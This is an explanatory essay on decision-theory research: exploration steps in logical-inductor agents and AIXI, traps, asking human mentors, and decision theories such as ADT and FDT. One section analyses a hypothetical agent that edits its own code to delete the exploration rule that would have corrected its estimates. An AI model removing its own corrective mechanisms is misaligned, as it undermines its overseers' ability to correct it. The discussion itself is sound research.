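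Logical-inductor decision theory in its usual form cannot make this calculation, because the agent on round n maximises only Uₙ. That utility leaves out any effect on later rounds, whether a choice ruins them all or yields information that helps in them. Appel objects that this setting assumes away the traps that the real world contains. His argument gives a reason to distrust the setting, but it does not show an error in density-zero exploration, because the loss from exploring does vanish in the limit in the setting for which Garrabrant designed it.

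An agent might also use a cruder exploration rule because working out the value of information takes too much computation. The commenter who raised this point compared finding the best policy by the agent's own beliefs with posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole environments. For a finite list of finite environments, posterior sampling runs in polynomial time. The commenter thought that finding the best policy does not, but was not completely sure of the proof.

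### Caution that never ends

AIXI can also fail in a way that exploration would fix, as Appel admits. The universal Turing machine that defines AIXI's prior, in effect a programming language, determines which programs are short. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of machine make the agent follow an arbitrary course of action forever, because the prior gives high probability to a world in which the agent goes to hell if it ever departs from that course.

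For example, suppose that obeying gives a reward of 0.5 a round, and that disobeying gives 0 a round forever if the hell hypothesis is true and 1 a round forever if it is false. An agent that assigns the hell hypothesis a probability of 60% expects 0.4 a round from disobeying, so it obeys. As long as it obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the probability stays at 60%. Appel compares this to an enforcing trader's hold over a logical inductor. An exploration step would let the agent discover that disobeying is better if the hell hypothesis is false, but would leave it with 0 a round forever if the hypothesis is true.

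One way to require that the agent eventually escape every such lock-in is to require asymptotic optimality. Roughly, this means that in every environment under consideration, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that anyone could still obtain from its position. Catt's thesis includes joint work with Michael Cohen and Hutter showing that such an agent will eventually be incapacitated, because it has to keep testing actions that have always seemed bad in case they have become good. The agent can still be optimal after a disaster because its reward is compared only with what is obtainable from its current position. If it is in a trap where every action gives no reward, no one in that position could do better.

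One objection to this result is that nobody needs an agent that performs well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure the laws won't change, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent still has to either give up some knowledge or risk destroying itself.

Appel's remedy is for the agent to ask someone. In Kosoy's delegative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent learns what a human wants by observing the human's actions, and it lets the human choose when it suspects that an action may be a trap. It can eventually outperform the human. Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, similarly explores only by following a human mentor's policy. It asks less often over time and learns to outperform the mentor, but it is not asymptotically optimal. In simulations on a 10×10 grid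 with traps, averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. The test is small, but the theorem behind it supports Appel's argument well beyond logical inductors.

Human advisers make mistakes too, and if an adviser has a constant probability of choosing a trap, an agent that relies on the adviser loses reward in proportion to the length of its life. Kosoy replied that the agent's policy and the adviser's both depend on how long the agent has to last, so the guarantee doesn't concern one fixed policy running forever, and that the chance of entering a trap tends to zero as that period grows. The adviser must therefore be more careful the longer the period is, which is a demanding requirement.

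It also leaves open how the adviser learned what is safe. Parents keep toddlers away from electrical sockets, and people later draw on what civilisation already knows, but humanity as a whole had no one to teach it. Kosoy has suggested assuming that the world contains a series of increasingly powerful learners, each of which can run long enough to make the next one safe without much risk of hitting a trap itself. If the first learner has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per step and needs a thousand steps, its total risk is about 0.1%.

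### Whether evidence can rule out traps

Appel expected needless caution to fade once an agent understood its world reasonably well, because evidence from elsewhere would expose most false traps. The agent can learn about a full nuclear exchange from modelling and from small tests in uninhabited places. If a giant particle accelerator could make the vacuum of space collapse, the physics responsible should be detectable at lower energies. A world exactly like ours, except for an extra law that destroys everything when the agent takes one particular action, needs a longer program. If the law takes 20 bits to specify, the prior gives that world about a millionth of the weight it gives ours. Only a trap that the agent could not detect without taking the action would cause trouble.

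The commenter who replied thought traps were a bigger problem than that. A prior over all programs also contains simple hypotheses designed to predict well until some critical moment and then make manipulative predictions. Such a hypothesis might describe a world whose inhabitants want to influence the agent, which the commenter called an acausal attack. The agent then faces an irreversible decision, and its record of good predictions doesn't help because the manipulative hypothesis has the same record. The commenter again proposed delegation, since a delegative agent hands over the choice at that point.

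The same commenter argued that whether something counts as a trap depends on how one divides up one's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If this is a single random environment, A is simply the better choice. But the same situation can also be described as a mixture of deterministic worlds. In some of those worlds A leads to hell and B to heaven, so A is a trap, and the agent can't learn which world it is in before choosing. Its beliefs are the same under both descriptions, and A is still the right choice.

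Quantum physics might be like this. If some unknown deterministic theory underlies it, a strategy that is optimal for an agent that knows only quantum theory could look suicidal to one that knows the deeper theory. The commenter also extended Appel's vacuum example, suggesting that a controlled collapse of the vacuum might be the only escape from the heat death of the universe, and that nobody could learn whether it would work without experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse.

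The commenter concluded that no realistic design can be almost certain to handle every trap, but that an agent can be optimal judged by our own beliefs. This conclusion undermines Appel's assurance that evidence will usually identify the traps. It doesn't justify the exploration step either, because by those same beliefs an agent should choose A, and a rule that makes it occasionally try B sends it to hell more often.

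### Would an agent delete its own exploration step?

Appel also predicted that an agent with an exploration step would remove it from its own code as it matured, because exploration is dangerous. AIXI's policy by definition has the highest expected utility according to AIXI's beliefs, so AIXI cannot expect to do better by adding exploration.

Another commenter was not convinced. If exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, it will keep the step, but recognising it is difficult. In the five-and-ten problem, while an enforcing trader holds the ten's estimated value near 0, the agent expects to lose 0.5 each time it explores and to learn nothing. If it could edit its code, it would delete the rule that would have corrected that estimate. AIXI under the threat of hell would do the same. Appel may well be right that such agents would remove the step, but that is poor evidence that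 they would be better off without it. The agent has also never run without the step, so its estimate of what would happen if it removed the step is itself about an untried action.

The commenter thought there was a stronger case for keeping the chicken rule. The rule never has to be triggered, and an agent could see that without the rule, it could no longer reason about the actions it doesn't take. The commenter compared this to the transparent Newcomb problem, where the boxes are see-through and the predictor fills the big one only if the agent would leave the small one even after seeing that both are full. In both cases, what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise affects its actual situation. An agent might therefore start out with the chicken rule and later decide, for good reasons, not to use it in cases such as Troll Bridge.

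Real exploration may turn out differently, because Löb's theorem strongly influences the results about proof-based agents. Sam Eisenstat had pointed out to the commenter that the theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has probability at least 0.95". If P and "if P then Q" each have probability 0.95, Q may have a probability of only 0.90, so reasoning that works for proofs can lead to a conclusion whose probability is below the threshold.

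*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up this probabilistic case. It defines a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Its simplest theorem is about an agent that uses expected utility to choose a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent could then achieve anything that self-modification would achieve by choosing a suitable policy, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

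This theorem covers only agents that always maximise expected utility, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose exploration step sometimes overrides its choice. If anything, it supports Appel, because when exploring is worthwhile by the agent's own estimates, the best policy already includes it, and forcing the agent to explore more can't raise its expected utility. But Demski and colleagues measure expected utility by the agent's own beliefs, and the reason for exploring was that those beliefs may be wrong in ways the agent cannot see. Their assumption about outward behaviour also excludes the troll, which reacts to why the agent crossed.

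An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, drops the requirement that the agent already know every logical consequence of its beliefs. In one version, requiring the agent to explore means it can reach the best policy, and still have no reason to modify itself, without special assumptions about how the payoffs fit together. But the model it builds on gives each combination of actions a fixed value, regardless of what the agent has done before, so none of its actions can be a trap.

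## Predictors that cannot foresee exploration, and designs that drop the exploration step

Exploration steps can mislead an agent even when every mistake is reversible. They show the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but in some problems the payoff depends mainly on what someone expected the agent to do. Appel's warning that conditionals are not counterfactuals matters most in these problems. Garrabrant had described one in 2017.

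### A reward for being predictable

Garrabrant starts from the exploring agent for five-and-ten and changes the utility function. The agent still gets a little more for taking the ten, but gets a much larger reward if the logical inductor expects it to take the five. This is basically Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows, because the predictor and the agent rely on the same inductor.

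To illustrate with made-up numbers, let the payoff be the action plus 100 times the inductor's probability that the agent takes the five:

```
U = A + 100 · P(A = 5)
```

An agent that always took the five, and was known to, would get 105 a round. One that always took the ten would get 10. If the agent explores on 1% of rounds, the figures are:

| Habit | P(A = 5) | Payoff from the five | Payoff from the ten | Average |
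|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| Usually the ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

The inductor cannot identify exploratory rounds, so its prediction is the same whichever note the agent takes. In those rounds, the ten therefore always pays 5 more. An agent that starts with the better habit learns to give it up, and nothing it sees afterwards makes it return to that habit.

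The estimates are correct for any single round. The prediction is fixed by the time the agent acts, and taking the ten pays 5 more, which is how a causal decision theorist would defend taking it. But the agent ends up with a habit that earns a tenth as much, and its conditional expectations can't show this because the predictor never foresees a departure from the current habit.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect its exploratory defections, so they yield high utility and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually comes to expect defection and defects too, but the agent treats this change as unrelated to its own choices.

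A much stronger predictor would foresee the exploration and reward only the exploratory fives, so the agent would learn to take the five. Garrabrant's second obstacle would still remain. In a version of the counterfactual mugging problem, the agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on whether the predictor predicts that the agent would have taken the five had the bit been 0. The agent takes the ten in both cases, because when the bit is 1 it can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0 there is no reward to win. Yet before learning the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the five when the bit is 0.

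### Exploring where others can see it

Demski responded in *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017) by proposing to let the predictor foresee the exploration, so that the agent would learn what happens when it takes an action reliably. Demski saw two problems with doing this directly. If the agent's own inductor can foresee the exploration, it becomes certain about the agent's action, and its expectations for the other actions may again be meaningless. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect, so the agent learns to defect.

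To deal with the opponent, Demski would have the agent explore over policies instead of actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a policy could set the agent's chance of cooperating according to how likely it thinks the opponent is to cooperate. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the opponent's. An opponent who knows it is facing NicerBot does best by cooperating, so the agent learns that NicerBot works well and starts to use it on ordinary rounds. Demski admitted that this argument has flaws. The standard logical-inductor agents would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent would also defect in order to get an even more generous policy, because it could teach the agent which policies to use.

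Demski proposed addressing the problem of certainty by making the decision in two stages. The agent runs its inductor for a short time and uses this early stage, which still cannot predict its own exploration, to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the result. Anyone who computes for longer than the early stage can work out what it chose. In the game above, if the early stage chooses the note and the later stage makes the prediction, taking the five while exploring yields 105 and taking the ten while exploring yields 10, so the agent learns to take the five.

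The first stage should be late enough to have good judgement but early enough for the predictor to predict it, and it is unclear how early that is. Demski wanted the agent to decide at the earliest stage where it can do so sensibly, but could not say what "sensibly" should mean. A policy that responds to everything the later inductor believes would also be far too large to evaluate, so the agent would have to base it on a few key beliefs.

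*An environment for studying counterfactuals*, posted in July 2018, points out that even with early exploration, the later stages of the inductor can't evaluate certain actions by conditioning, because they predict that the agent won't take them. The post proposes a test in which an agent receives an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore, and must then state what it expects from each action. An agent that ignores the observation can evaluate every action but wastes information, while one that uses it may assign probability zero to some actions.

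A commenter there called exploration a hack and thought an agent should need only the uncertainty it naturally has, before it finishes thinking, about what it will decide. Another asked why, then, nearly all bandit algorithms explore. The answer was that a gambler with many plays left explores to gain information for later plays, whereas these agents explore in one-off problems just to make their expectations well defined. This distinction helps Appel's case, since Appel objects only to the second kind.

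### Choosing the most promising model

In September 2018 Appel returned to a design from late 2016 that has no exploration step. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes it, the agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of candidate models of its environment. Each model is a program that takes a strategy, such as "always take the ten", and returns the utility that the strategy would earn. A round goes like this:

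1. For each model, the agent uses its logical inductor to estimate which strategy earns the most in that model, and how much.
2. It puts its own program into each model and compares the expected result with the utility it actually expects to get. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks to zero over time, it sets the model aside.
3. Among the models that pass, it picks the one with the highest best score and follows the best strategy for that model.

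An enforcing trader can't keep the estimated value of the ten low here. A model's output for "always take the ten" is a mathematical fact that the inductor can check whether or not the agent takes the ten, so bets on it eventually settle. Overestimates also tend to be corrected, because the agent acts on them and earns less than predicted, and the model then fails the comparison with reality.

Appel tested the theory on "agent simulates predictor", a problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. Taking action 2 pays $1,000, and the agent also gets $1 million times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking action 1. An exploring agent ends up with $1,000 a round, for the same reason that it takes the ten in Garrabrant's game. A correct model of this problem uses the strategy twice, once for the agent's action and once for the prediction. In that model, "always take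 action 1" earns $1 million and "always take action 2" earns $1,000. The agent can make this comparison without surprising the predictor, and if it learns to use the correct model, it takes action 1. The theory still fails at counterfactual mugging. For that problem, a commenter suggested choosing the strategy with little computation and running it with more, which is similar to what Demski had suggested.

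The list of models has to be finite because the agent is so optimistic. Suppose a button always gives a shock, but the agent has an infinite list of models, one for each number n, in which the button gives n shocks and then pays 1 forever. After any number of shocks, some model still fits the record and predicts that the next press will pay, so the agent keeps pressing. A commenter suggested penalising more complex models, as some bandit algorithms do. Appel also noted that the theory optimises each choice separately and does not naturally handle sequences of choices, so it doesn't provide the long-term planning that *Musings on Exploration* called for.

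### A failed theorem and its repair

The original paper on the theory included a theorem that, roughly, an agent that picks the best strategy for a model does at least as well in that model, over the long run, as every strategy on its list. Appel found counterexamples. In one, a predictor works out which of two boxes this kind of agent will choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which is worth $10 to the agent. Whichever box the agent leans towards, the other looks better, so it takes each about half the time. It averages about $5, while always taking the plain box averages about $500.

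In a less contrived counterexample, the agent has to make the same move as a copy of itself. Always choosing the first move and always choosing the second both work perfectly, but the original theory mixes equally good strategies, so the copies often choose different moves. A commenter who had helped invent the theory replied that nobody could construct the box problem for the original version. The commenter accepted that the proof contained an error but thought something like the theorem might still be provable.

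Another problem arose in the game of Chicken, where two identical agents drive at each other and each can swerve or go straight. One model has the chosen strategy driving both cars, while another has it driving only the agent's own car, with the actual agent driving the other. The models make the same prediction when the agent itself drives both cars, so comparing them with reality rules out neither. If the agent reliably swerves, the second model predicts that going straight will win, so the agent and its opponent both switch to going straight. As a result, the agent alternates unpredictably between the models and sometimes crashes into itself.

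Appel's repair, in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (October 2018), adds two requirements. First, a model must correctly predict what happens when the agent uses each model on the list. Second, putting a strategy into a model must give the same value as conditioning, within that model, on the agent using that strategy. The title refers to this second requirement, since causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by intervening and evidential decision theory (EDT) by conditioning. Appel multiplies each error by the probability that the agent makes the choice in question, so a poor estimate for a very unlikely choice does little harm.

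Appel proved that, with these filters, the agent's average shortfall relative to one that always uses the best strategy for the true model tends to zero. The proof assumes that a true model is on the list and passes both filters. It also assumes that, averaged over time, the inductor correctly estimates both the actual utility and the best strategy's utility in the true model. Appel could not extend the result to a list that grows over time, mainly because it is hard to guarantee that the true model passes the filters.

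A commenter knew of no case where the repaired theory does better than the ordinary logical-inductor agent. The ordinary agent's estimates, treated as a model, always pass both filters, and any rival model that passes must have a lower best score. The commenter also thought the theorem compared the agent with the wrong standard, since the best-strategy agent itself takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee exploration.

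This criticism looks serious, because the second filter seems to remove what made the theory attractive. Suppose the agent in the million-dollar problem takes action 1 on an unpredictable half of rounds. The correct model predicts $1 million for "always take action 1", but the rounds on which the agent takes action 1 pay only $500,000, because the predictor assigns that action probability one half. The filter treats the difference as an error and rejects the model that would have led the agent to take action 1.

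### Exploration that stays in the definition

Jessica Taylor took a different approach in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, posted three days after Appel's September write-up. A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that compares two conditional probabilities, even for programs that consult the device themselves. In the post's version of the problem, an agent wins if it takes the ten and loses if it takes the five. Taylor's agent uses the oracle to compare its chances of winning given each choice, and makes the choice with the better chance.

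The oracle's answers must be accurate in a world where the agent acts on them, but this requirement alone does not rule out taking the five. If the agent is certain to take the five, the chance of winning given the ten is undefined, so the oracle may give any answer, including one that leads the agent to take the five. Taylor noticed that this situation is extremely unstable. If the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the ten, its chance of winning is exactly 1 given the ten and exactly 0 given the five.

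Taylor therefore starts from fully mixed beliefs, which give every possible set of oracle answers some probability, and works out the accurate answers for each. Certainty is allowed only if it is a limit of such cases or a mixture of such limits. Suppose the probability of taking the ten is 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and so on. The accurate answer is "the ten" every time, so it is also the answer in the limit. This rules out certainty about taking the five, and the agent takes the ten with probability 1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that acceptable beliefs exist. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only equilibria that still hold when players make small mistakes.

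The small probabilities appear only in the definition, so the agent never actually takes the five and loses nothing to exploration. But the proof covers a finite set of programs with an imaginary device. Taylor left open whether the method could work with logical inductors, what happens when several such agents meet, and whether a version of Troll Bridge defeats it. Taylor handles more than two actions by chaining two-way choices, but later noted that this sometimes goes wrong.

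Taylor also remarks that the optimism in asymptotic decision theory "is a type of exploration". Appel counted the lack of exploration steps as an advantage of the theory, and is right that the agent has no separate rule that fires at unpredictable moments. But Taylor seems right in the sense that matters for safety, because the agent picks the model that predicts the best outcome, regardless of how probable that model is, and tests it by acting on it. Suppose one model predicts that an untried lever yields 1, another predicts that it destroys the agent, and a familiar action yields 0.5. If both models fit everything the agent has seen, it pulls the lever. AIXI would first weigh how likely each model is.

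### Later theories

Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy. Kosoy explained the theory on the podcast AXRP (2021), which describes it as also covering environments that can simulate the agent and reward or punish it now for what it would do later.

Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 theory of bounded inductive rationality evaluates agents only by the rewards they receive, and does not define what reward an untaken option would have given. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of the total promised. The agent must also not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run.

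Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent as an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which can shrink in proportion to 1/n on round n. As with density-zero exploration, the amounts shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit, so each hypothesis can always eventually afford another test. Suppose one option reliably yields 0.5, and a hypothesis keeps promising 1 for another option that yields nothing. With an allowance of 1/n, that hypothesis receives about 14.4 in total over the first million rounds. Once the reliable option has a funded bidder, each test costs the hypothesis at least 0.5, so the agent tests it at most about thirty times in those rounds.

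The agent doesn't need random numbers, and no rule overrides the auction. But it still has to keep trying options that have always turned out worse than expected, so it is as exposed to traps as any agent that explores forever.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring randomisation, partly because the requirement belongs with regret, a standard they think can favour the wrong behaviour. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward the best available option would have given. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent takes the first option with probability p, that option gives 1/4 + p/2 and the second gives p/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimised regret would therefore give up two-thirds of the reward it could get by always taking the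 first option.

Their agents learn to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. This follows from a theorem about options that yield at least some amount whenever the agent takes them. If the agent can efficiently identify such an option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome of Garrabrant's game. If the agent usually takes the ten and the predictor fails to predict its occasional tests of the five, those tests yield about 5, not 105, so the theorem's condition isn't met. Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the theory allows them to settle on mutual defection or many other outcomes.

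In more recent work, the agent also predicts its own actions. *embedded universal predictive intelligence* is a discussion of a 2025 framework that extends AIXI in this way. The agent is uncertain about both itself and its surroundings, and can reason about others that run similar algorithms. One participant describes the approach as halfway between logical induction and an earlier method based on reflective oracles. Self-prediction gives the agent a principled probability for each of its actions, but does not by itself make its estimates for rare actions reliable.

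Taylor now doubts that some of the counterfactuals researchers have been looking for exist. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) chooses an action by considering what would follow if its own algorithm returned something other than what it in fact returns. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argues that this question is not well posed and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. The argument explicitly excludes evidential theories that use logical uncertainty, which include the standard exploring agents. If Taylor is right, Appel's point that conditionals are not counterfactuals still identifies a real defect in what agents learn from exploration, but there may be no correct logical counterfactual for a better agent to compute instead.
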